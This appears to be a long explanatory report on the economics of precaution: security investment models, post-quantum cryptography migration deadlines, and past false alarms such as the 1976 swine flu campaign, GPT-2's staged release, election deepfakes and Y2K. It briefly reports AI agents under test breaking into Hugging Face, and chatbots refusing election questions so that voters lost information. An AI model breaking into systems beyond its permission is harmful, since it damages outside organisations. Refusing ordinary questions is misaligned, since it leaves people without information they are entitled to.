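If *vL* is below $1 million, even the first dollar spent prevents less than a dollar of loss, so the firm should spend nothing. For example, a 0.9% chance of losing $100 million gives a *vL* of $900,000. A firm can therefore assess a risk seriously and correctly decide not to spend anything on it yet.

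In this model, the best investment can also be zero for a very vulnerable system. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) gives examples where it is zero at both low and high vulnerability. This happens with the formula *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1). With α again at one per million dollars and a possible loss of $20 million, the first dollar saves only 92 cents if *v* is 1% and about 20 cents if *v* is 99%, so neither is worth spending. At 50% it saves nearly $7, and the firm should spend about $2.8 million. Small improvements to the most vulnerable systems aren't worth their cost, so it may be cheaper to replace those systems or move the data elsewhere.

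### Is 37% the most a firm should spend?

*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains that, for the two families of formulas Gordon and Loeb considered, the best investment never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the first example above, that limit is $3.68 million. The 1/*e* limit became the model's most popular result. The professors' own school, the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), summarised it as advice that firms should generally spend only a small fraction of the expected loss.

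Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling was universal. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it wasn't, with an example in which a firm may need to spend up to 50%. Slightly looser assumptions allow still higher shares. But *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) credits the mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov with a 2012 proof that the rule holds in general. If both results are correct, the proof must rest on conditions that Willemson's example doesn't meet.

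An ordinary purchase can also be worth making above the ceiling. At a probability of 5%, the $100 million attack has an expected loss of $5 million, and 37% of that is $1.84 million. The $2 million defence costs more than this but is still worth buying. The Gordon–Loeb formulas assume that a firm can buy protection in small amounts, each less useful than the last, but this defence comes only as a whole. Many real defences also have to be bought whole, such as a backup system, half of which may be useless.

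The best amount to spend also depends on how attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to the calculation and finds that a defender may do best to spend up to the entire possible loss. The best amount can also jump from nothing to a very large sum, because enough protection makes the attacker give up. In this analysis, the amount given by the Gordon–Loeb model is generally too low.

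For a new threat, the most uncertain number is often α, because nobody has measured how much protection the money buys. With an expected loss of $10 million and the first formula, the best budget changes as follows:

| Reduction in risk from the first $1 million | Best spending |
|---|---|
| 9% | $0 |
| 29% | $2.5 million |
| 50% | $2.16 million |
| 91% | $0.9 million |

A firm should spend little when defences barely work, and also when they work so well that a small budget is enough. Finding out how well a particular defence works is therefore more useful than relying on the 37% ceiling.

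### Estimating a loss with no history

Both methods need a probability and a loss, which are hard to estimate for an event that has never happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that one group should write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and another should estimate how likely and costly each one is. They want to counter what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

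Terrorism insurance in the United States offers a precedent, because a federal programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. In one case, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes in Atlanta at 11:00 on a Tuesday morning, and the wind carries the caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Nobody has carried out such an attack, but an insurer can check which properties it covers in that area and calculate what it would owe.

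For AI, the procedure would have six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a non-profit organisation, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Insurance specialists estimate its probability and the loss it would cause.
3. Meanwhile, they adjust their estimates in response to real events.
4. The agency combines the estimates into an overall figure for that kind of risk.
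5. It publishes the story and the figure.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

Carpenter and colleagues favour having different people write the stories and estimate how likely they are. A writer who has spent weeks making a disaster convincing is badly placed to judge its likelihood. They also want the stories to include causes and possible countermeasures, so that readers can find the point where someone could have prevented the harm.

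If the events occur at a steady average rate, the expected yearly loss is each event's yearly rate multiplied by its average loss, added up over all the events. Three invented scenarios show how this works:

| Scenario | Frequency | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run fraud against banks | Once in 20 years | $200 million | $10 million |
| Long failure of a power grid | Once in 200 years | $5 billion | $25 million |
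| Engineered epidemic | Once in 10,000 years | $2 trillion | $200 million |

The total is $235 million a year, and 85% of it comes from the epidemic, whose frequency is the hardest to estimate. If such an epidemic happens once in 100,000 years, the total falls to $55 million.

The terrorism precedent doesn't help much with this difficulty. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise estimated their losses from an attack, and they have experience pricing damaged buildings and medical treatment, but the exercise didn't test whether they could judge the attack's probability. Checking a forecast of one grid failure in 200 years would also take centuries.

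A scenario's details also make its risk hard to estimate. A bomb will almost certainly never go off at that exact corner and hour, so the useful probability is the chance of any broadly similar attack. But the loss depends on the details, and a bomb in a small town would do far less damage. Someone has to decide how many similar events each scenario represents, and the total depends heavily on that choice.

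The mathematical model also assumes that nobody forgets a recorded scenario and that the average loss is finite. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. For example, if the chance of an event costing more than *x* million dollars is 1/*x*, the average loss is about $7 million when counting only events that cost up to $1 billion. Including events that cost up to $1 trillion doubles the average, and it keeps rising as the limit rises. An estimate of expected loss would then depend mainly on the limit the analyst chose.

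Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove all ambiguity, and its total omits scenarios nobody has thought of. The method is more convincing for estimating the size of a loss than its probability. The size alone is still useful, because the cost–loss rule then gives the probability above which a defence is worth buying. If a $10 million measure would prevent half of the $5 billion loss from the grid failure, it is worth buying when the chance of that failure is above 0.4%. It is easier to judge whether the chance exceeds 0.4% than to estimate it exactly.

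### When is it too late to start?

A defence that is worth its price can still arrive too late. The clearest rule for timing comes from cryptography, where a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once such a computer exists, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later".

The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Data is at risk if:

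*X* + *Y* > *Z*

*X* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* is the number of years needed to move to safe encryption, and *Z* is the number of years until a quantum computer can break current encryption. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 6 years to change its systems, and expects such a computer in 12 years. Since 10 + 6 is more than 12, the hospital is already late. Records sent in year 6, just before the change is complete, must stay secret until year 16, four years after the quantum computer arrives. To protect everything, the hospital would have to finish the change by year 2.

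How soon work should start depends on the data and the system. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) gives payment card data a secrecy period of about 5 to 10 years, and a cloud system can change its encryption in a few months to two years. If the two add up to 7 years, such a system could wait. Industrial equipment often stays in use for 10 to 20 years or longer, so work on it needs to start much earlier.

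Digital signatures prove who sent a message or approved a payment, and a forger can't benefit from recording them in advance the way an eavesdropper can with encrypted data. Signatures protect the ownership of cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Ethereum. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) estimates that if these two networks start switching to quantum-resistant signatures in 2026, they can finish by about 2029 to 2031, before a quantum computer could break the old ones, even if it arrives early, in 2035. In its scenarios, the danger comes from delaying the start until around 2033, mainly because the networks' participants can't agree on what to do.

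### What does another year of delay cost?

Mosca's inequality uses a single known value for *Z*, but nobody knows when the machine will arrive. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (Shaw, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 26 experts gave a 28 to 49% chance of such a machine within 10 years and 51 to 70% within 15. The hospital's last vulnerable records need protection for another 16 years, and on these figures a machine will more likely than not exist by then.

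Shaw replaces the yes-or-no answer with a yearly cost. In simplified form, the loss from one more year of delay is the value of the new data sent in that year, multiplied by the share that spies can record and by the chance that a machine arrives while the data is still sensitive. If the hospital sends data worth $5 million a year, spies can record half of it, and the chance is 40%, each year of delay costs $1 million. Postponing a $10 million migration for a year saves about $500,000 in interest at 5%, so the hospital should start now. (Shaw's full formula also reduces the cost to allow for data that an ordinary thief would steal first.)

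Shaw applied the formula to four publicly documented computer systems. In a national identity system, including the quantum threat moved the packets of personal data sent from enrolment centres from sixth place to first in order of urgency. Ordinary theft accounted for about $10,000 of the packets' yearly cost of delay, and quantum computers for about $800,000. In a banking system with shorter secrecy periods, the quantum threat raised the costs but didn't change the order. The inputs were assumptions from public documents, so these results illustrate the method and aren't reliable estimates of what the operators could lose.

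The value of the data and how quickly new data arrives accounted for 73 to 91% of the uncertainty in the quantum part of the cost, while the date a quantum computer arrives accounted for only 3 to 17%. This is partly because Shaw knew so little about the data. An organisation can improve its estimate by listing what it sends and how long each item must stay secret, which is much easier than predicting progress in quantum computing.

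Setting a deadline also involves a judgment about probability. *GAUGE* (2026) has work start once the chance of the quantum computer's arrival passes a threshold, and Mosca's inequality is the special case in which the dates are certain. A single deadline for everyone may therefore suit data that must stay secret only briefly but leave long-lived secrets with too little protection.

### Encryption from 1994 to December 2026

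In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described how a quantum computer could break widely used public-key encryption. The machine existed only in theory, so the risk was speculative, but its causal path was clear. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held its first conference on standards for quantum-resistant encryption in April 2018 (*Workshops and Timeline*, 2017). In August 2024, 30 years after Shor's work and before any known quantum computer could carry out the attack, NIST released the first three finished standards and encouraged administrators to start using them as soon as possible (NIST, 2024).

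Few people in the field still ask whether the work is necessary. Participants in the workshops described in *Irrelevant carrots and non-existent sticks* (2025) treated migration as essential and never questioned it, although no machine capable of the attack existed and one might never be built. Their agreement is weak evidence of the danger, because a group that never questions the need for the work can't notice a false alarm. The experts' probabilities and the long migration times are a better argument for doing it.

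In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that brought forward the US government's 2035 target for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. The Hacker News (2026) reports that agencies must protect key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key, on their most important systems by the end of 2030, and digital signatures by the end of 2031. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) adds that each agency must appoint someone to lead the migration. The government set these requirements although no quantum computer has yet caused the harm they are meant to prevent.

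Even the new deadline leaves some risk. If an agency uses the old encryption to send a file in December 2030, and the file must stay secret for 10 years, it needs protection until the end of 2040. The experts in the 2025 survey gave a 51 to 70% chance of a code-breaking machine by about then. Agencies with such files need to move them to the new encryption well before the deadline.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on certain mathematical problems involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several of the new standards depend on closely related problems. A group of cryptographers assessed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against the current standards, it needs far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations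 would be far too few. The attack is still a concern for the future because the computation it needs grows much more slowly than expected as one part of the system gets larger, and the group expects improvements.

The cryptographers still recommended continuing the migration. A quantum computer could break the old encryption with far fewer resources than the new attack needs, so delay would leave people with the weaker protection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

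Two days after Anthropic's announcement, US agencies revealed a separate problem. AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their migration immediately.

On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its new standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned migration, starting with high-risk systems. The NCSC also called for urgent action but left its timetable unchanged, with the highest-priority systems due to migrate by the end of 2030. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the new discovery was valid but would not name the affected algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.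 In an interview, he said the deadlines "aren't optional" and rejected the excuse that quantum computers might never arrive (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

Outsiders can't check a discovery whose details are secret, so they have to rely on the agencies' word. The discovery still exposes a weakness in the usual reading of Mosca's inequality. *Z* should be the time until anyone can break the encryption by any method. A planner who tracks only progress in quantum computing could miss a mathematical discovery that lets ordinary computers break it.

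The agencies' advice is also easier to follow than it was in 2018. Whitehouse estimated that quantum-resistant encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and many people will get it through automatic updates. The remaining cost falls mostly on organisations with old or specialised equipment, which also have the largest *Y*.

### Precaution against catastrophe

The formulas are harder to defend when nobody can give a reliable probability. Economists call this situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who described it in 1921. As Carpenter and colleagues note, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2023 that regulators must allow for such uncertainty because it will never disappear entirely.

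Sunstein opposes a general rule of precaution under which governments restrict anything that might be dangerous, because restrictions create dangers too. A ban on a new drug, for example, protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment. He makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In some of these cases, governments may choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. They should still consider what the precaution costs and which new risks it creates.

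The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued against requiring precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible, because people can imagine how almost any action might lead to one, including the precaution itself. For example, if a costly environmental treaty might cause an economic depression that leads to war, the rule would both require the treaty and forbid it.

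Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion. Under the cost–loss rule, the precaution is worth buying if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1%. Under maximin, a government would buy it even if the chance were one in a million, which makes the expected loss prevented only $100,000. Critics of maximin are right that it is a bad general rule, since the same $1 billion could prevent much more harm elsewhere.

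The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower version, which applies only if the probabilities are unreliable, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, and people give up little by choosing the safe option. The threatened outcomes must also be realistic, which rules out the most far-fetched scenarios. This version is persuasive for precautions that require little sacrifice against a harm with a plausible causal path. It gives little support to halting an entire technology, because people would give up a great deal, and anyone who proposes a halt still has to defend an estimate of how likely the harm is.

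An irreversible loss also weakens the argument from averages. A company that buys twenty defences can expect its gains and losses to even out over time, but only if it survives each loss. If a loss destroys the company, or a whole society, no later gains can offset it. Paying more than the expected loss to prevent it is then reasonable, though the cost–loss rule doesn't determine how much more.

Harm to outsiders is a simpler problem, because their losses can be added to the calculation. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* describes a 2015 extension of the Gordon–Loeb model in which including these losses raises the best investment by at most 37% of the outsiders' expected loss. In the first example above, the firm expected to lose $10 million and should have spent $2.16 million. If outsiders expect to lose another $30 million, the best amount to spend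 for everyone together is √40 − 1, or about $5.3 million. The firm has no financial reason to spend the extra $3.2 million unless the law or its customers make it pay for the damage. AI companies have the same incentive problem when they test agents that could break into other organisations' systems.

### Cheap steps that keep options open

A calculation shows when it pays to prepare a defence now and build it later, as suggested earlier for autonomous replication. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a new threat is real and will cause a $500 million loss. A full defence costs $20 million and takes two years to build. For $1 million, the company can design the defence, train staff and arrange suppliers, so that it can build quickly if a warning sign appears.

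| Plan | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | $15 million |
| Build the full defence now | $20 million |
| Prepare, if the sign always comes in time | $1.6 million |
| Prepare, if the sign comes in time half the time | $8.8 million |

The full defence fails the cost–loss rule because 3% is below the 4% threshold. Preparation is much better than doing nothing, even with an unreliable sign. It is worth its $1 million if at least about 7% of real threats give warning in time. The example leaves out false signs, which would add the cost of some unnecessary defences. It also assumes that the company will act on a real sign, which is easier with a trigger set in advance.

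A good example of such a step in encryption is crypto agility, the ability to replace an encryption method without interrupting the systems that use it. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) surveys ways to build this into software, hardware and networks. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends agility as part of the migration because cryptography is changing faster than organisations are used to. If someone improves Anthropic's attack enough to threaten the new standards, an agile organisation can switch again without repeating the whole migration. CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that one discovery is less likely to defeat both.

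Waiting is valuable only if the organisation can still prevent the harm when it decides to act. It often can when it is planning a defence against a new kind of attack, but not when spies are already recording its confidential messages to decrypt later. Designing a better encryption system keeps its future options open, but doesn't protect messages sent while the old encryption is still in use.

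## What does it cost to raise the alarm too early?

Acting before a harm appears can waste money, and the precaution itself can injure people. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against an influenza epidemic that never came, and some of them became seriously ill. By contrast, hardly anyone was worse off when OpenAI held back a language model for nine months in 2019. Studies of tornado warnings disagree about whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings.

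### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In early 1976 a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 recruits, but nobody found a case outside the base.

Two officials who led the response explained their reasoning 30 years later (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and there was just enough time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. They had finished that year's production and were about to slaughter the roosters. Once they did, they could not have restarted production for several months. A memo to the health secretary argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures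 better than unnecessary death and illness".

The cost–loss rule supports the memo. The campaign's budget was $137 million, and the 1968 influenza pandemic had killed 33,000 people in the country and cost it $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a similar economic loss, it was worth buying as long as the probability of such a pandemic was above 7%.

Other evidence also suggested that the virus was mild. When British researchers gave it to six volunteers, only four developed symptoms, all minor, and a study of monkeys supported the same conclusion. According to Hansen and Tickner, one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread. David Sencer, who then directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), thought this would be too slow. His concern was reasonable, because the campaign eventually vaccinated 45 million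 people in ten weeks, and at that pace it would have needed about 44 weeks to reach all 200 million Americans. But although the roosters meant that officials had to decide early whether to make the vaccine, they didn't have to decide early whether to give it to everyone. They could have started with the people at highest risk and waited for a second outbreak before vaccinating healthy adults.

By mid-December the virus had not reappeared, and the CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. Six of these patients had died. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December. A 2003 review by the US Institute of Medicine found that the evidence favoured a causal link with the vaccine, though Sencer and Millar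 still considered the cause unclear in 2006. A common later estimate is one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in total.

Federal and state agencies spent about $124 million on the campaign. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and Hansen and Tickner estimate that compensation and legal costs added about $100 million. At that total, the campaign would have been worth its cost only if the chance of a pandemic was above about 12%. That threshold is still low for a new virus that was spreading between people, so the original decision was easier to defend than the failure to plan a point at which to reconsider it. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who had publicly warned of a pandemic that February, defends immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* as the choice best supported by the science at the time.

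The damage to trust is harder to measure. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccines and a loss of confidence in officials, but some of this came from how the government ran the campaign. Vaccine makers refused to deliver until the government accepted liability for side effects, which suggested to the public that something was wrong with the vaccine. In January, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people injured by vaccines, but the Surgeon General's office returned the proposal with a handwritten note saying "This is not a problem."

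### GPT-2: a false alarm or a rehearsal?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI published only a small version, about a twelfth of the full size, because it feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It called this decision an experiment. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

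OpenAI studied the risk in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the next largest version's 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. When it published the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that well-funded government groups would be hard to observe.

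Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of keeping a scientific result from researchers who could have checked it. The delay also offered little protection. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Anyone could have used theirs, so the delay can't explain why so little misuse appeared that autumn.

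The alarm about GPT-2 itself was probably false, but the broader fear was just early. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). This is very close to what OpenAI had described in 2019, but it involved a much better model and editors who accepted the articles.

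One defence of GPT-2's staged release is that it let OpenAI practise working with outside testers, building detectors and releasing a model in stages while mistakes would do little harm. That is reasonable, but a rehearsal is only useful if people use what they learned. OpenAI did keep its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers in 2020, where it could cut off abusers. This also let it charge for access, so safety was not the only motive. The rehearsal also hurt the credibility of later warnings, because sceptics still cite GPT-2 whenever a company describes a new model as dangerous.

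### Did deepfakes decide elections?

The expected wave of deceptive fakes did not come in the 2024 elections. Beforehand, Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, had feared a fake "bombshell" in the last hours before a vote or just after it (Michigan Public, 2024). An early case seemed to confirm the danger. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

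For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case of AI use in that year's elections that WIRED had collected worldwide. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. They estimated that a fake similar to each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using an actor or a photo editor. Fakes made without AI were also far more common. One American project found seven times as many of them as AI fakes.

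The review's explanation is that making a lie was never the expensive part. Someone still has to get it in front of voters, and the people most likely to believe it already agree with it. This argument is persuasive for a single fake but less so for thousands, because a price of a few hundred dollars per video adds up if every town gets a different one. The 78 cases also include only those that somebody noticed, and the review deliberately leaves out the "liar's dividend", in which a politician dismisses a genuine recording as AI-generated.

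Later elections were harder tests. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news report showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. This was close to what Farid had feared, but Connolly won with about 63% of the vote.

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times the 2024 amount, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). One ad shows an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, calling "radicalised white men" the greatest domestic terrorist threat. Talarico never filmed it (Reuters, 2026, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*). More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political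 campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

Talarico won, and Republicans lost many other races. Javaid (2026) concluded in an NPR headline, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The results are weak evidence that the ads didn't sway voters, since a candidate can win despite an ad that lost him two percentage points. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, still list the technology's effectiveness as an open question. The results do count against the stronger claim that such ads would decide elections regardless of other factors. The spending also fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because the $187 million paid for promotion. The fakes reached voters mostly through political groups with advertising budgets, and much less through the anonymous last-minute forgers many people had been watching for.

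The alarm of 2024 led Google and OpenAI to stop their chatbots from answering many election questions, which spared voters some errors but also deprived them of information. Repeated warnings about fakes may also lead people to distrust real recordings. Experts interviewed in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) worried that voters would start to doubt what is real, though nobody has separated the effect of the warnings from that of the fakes.

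### The year-2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In 2000, a program that worked out the age of someone born in 1965 would calculate 00 − 65 and get −65. Programmers feared that errors like this would stop payments, power stations and medical equipment on 1 January. Very little went wrong. The research company IDC estimated that the world had spent $308 billion on preparations, including $134 billion in the United States.

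The quiet New Year of 2000 is almost no evidence of whether the Y2K repairs worked or the danger was imaginary, because either would explain it. Places that did little to prepare are better evidence. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States, Britain or Australia, and they also had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded in 2005 that much of the money had been wasted. He also pointed to small businesses in rich countries, many of which had waited to see what broke.

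The comparison between countries has several weaknesses. A bank in Milan that used American software got the American fixes in its next update. Countries that started late could copy methods that others had paid to develop and skip equipment that others had found to be safe. Some also depended less on old, custom-written programs, which were the hardest to fix. Small businesses mostly used standard software too, so their experience is weak evidence about a national pension system.

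The Y2K bug was real. Because of a date error, a screening programme in Sheffield, England, wrongly told more than 150 pregnant women that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The US military temporarily could not process information from some of its spy satellites. IDC estimated that Americans spent another $13 billion in 2000 and 2001 on remaining problems.

The year-2000 problem was therefore not a false alarm in the way that swine flu was. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program fail, so repairing the computers in banks, hospitals and power networks was sensible. It is still unclear whether the last part of the budget was necessary, since it paid for checking lifts, office equipment and other devices that rarely used the date or could be repaired within a day. If governments had left a sample of these harmless systems alone and recorded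 what happened, they would know how much of the $308 billion was necessary.

### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

People may stop believing warnings after too many false alarms. Tornado warnings are a good way to test this because the United States issues many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. The three studies below used the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that are false.

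| Study | What it measured | Result where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter (2009) | Deaths and injuries in US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 | More deaths and injuries |
| Trainor and colleagues (2015) | What people did after recent tornado warnings | Less sheltering |
| Lim and colleagues (2019) | What about 4,000 people in the south-eastern states said they did | No clear difference |

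Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found the largest effect. Tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people in areas where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, which is a typical amount of variation between areas. They allowed for other differences between tornadoes, but they did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to detect or homes that are less safe.

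For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of each storm and asked what they had done. Their figures imply that for every ten-percentage-point rise in a county's false-alarm ratio, the odds of taking any protective action fell by about 18%. Yet the people they interviewed had little idea how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the ratio in most areas was above 50%. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result because they knew of no earlier quantitative evidence of a direct link, and other researchers still need to confirm it.

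*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto) found no such link. The people who thought false alarms were most common were slightly more likely to say they had taken action. But the false-alarm ratio in respondents' counties averaged 87 to 88%, and for about 30% of respondents it was 100%. Because so few of them lived in places with reliable warnings, the study could easily have missed an effect.

Together these studies suggest that false alarms weaken the response somewhat but don't eliminate it. Even true warnings can lose their effect. In the first months of the war in Ukraine, people's response to air-raid alerts prevented as many as 45% of casualties, but the alerts became less effective over time (University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine*, 2023).

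Issuing fewer warnings does not always help. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and short notice led to about the same number of deaths from tornadoes, so forecasters could not save lives by issuing fewer warnings and missing more tornadoes, or by issuing more warnings and raising more false alarms. The only clear way to save more people was to make better forecasts.

A tornado warning sends people to a cellar for half an hour, and they know by evening whether it was right, whereas a warning about AI may lead to years of spending without anyone ever learning clearly whether it was justified. The fear of raising a false alarm may also do harm. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but very large risks because they expect to be called alarmist if nothing happens.

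### Three wider charges

Critics also argue that early alarms draw money away from dealing with harms that are already happening. Hansen and Tickner note that the swine flu campaign took resources from other serious health risks. For AI, the evidence is mostly about attention. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential dangers from AI became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured worry rather than spending, however, and a team of five security engineers still has to divide its time between projects. The best reply is to choose defences that help against both present and speculative harms, such as limits on what an AI agent can send.

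A second objection is that early rules lock in the wrong remedy, because nobody yet knows what form the harm will take. Labels were a popular answer to election deepfakes, for example, yet most AI campaign videos in 2026 had none. But waiting can lock in the technology itself. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, observed in 1980 that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but its effects are hard to predict. By the time the effects are clear, businesses depend on it and change is expensive. A rule that expires or must be reviewed reduces the risk of locking in the wrong remedy without waiting until the technology is hard to change. The Montreal Protocol on CFCs worked this way. Governments first agreed to halve production, and less than two years later ministers accepted that it had to stop.

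The third charge is that warnings serve the companies that issue them. Calling a product dangerously powerful is good advertising, and expensive safety rules can keep out smaller competitors. Consultants earned large fees from the year-2000 problem, but the fault they described was real. A warner's financial interest is therefore a reason to check the evidence, not to reject it. Companies also profit from reassurance. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some industries recruited respected scientists to cast doubt on evidence against their products. AI companies have interests on both sides, and some spent millions before the 2026 midterms lobbying against laws they didn't want, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). A warning deserves more trust when outsiders can test it and when the remedy is costly for the company that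 proposes it.

### Resilience instead of prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor combine several of these objections in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work and cautious about using AI where mistakes are dangerous. That pace would leave time to observe problems and respond. They also doubt that governments can weigh the benefits of preventing a speculative catastrophe against the drawbacks, since nobody can give its probability with any confidence.

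They mainly criticize nonproliferation, meaning rules that keep powerful models in the hands of a few approved companies. They argue that such rules would be hard to enforce because the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling. The rules would also concentrate power and create a single point of failure, because if one restricted model leaked, a society that had relied on the restriction would have little practice defending itself.

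Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb and repair harm whatever its source. They want most defences against misuse placed where attacks arrive. A model asked to write a marketing email has no information about whether a business or a fraudster will send it, but a mail filter can check the sender's address and the link in the message. They would spend public money on protecting software and other likely targets, on incident reporting, and on research that reduces uncertainty. This spending would be useful even if the feared AI never appeared, because ordinary criminals attack the same targets. Similarly, the swine flu campaign's system for detecting side effects remained useful after the virus failed to spread, while most of the vaccine did not.

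The best reply is that resilience depends on surviving the first incident and learning from it. A society can recover from a wave of fraud, but it may not recover from an engineered epidemic that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine. Some defences also take years to build, so waiting for the first incident would waste the time that slow adoption is supposed to provide. Nor does slow adoption protect everyone, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in a developer's tests and customers had not yet had a chance to reject them.

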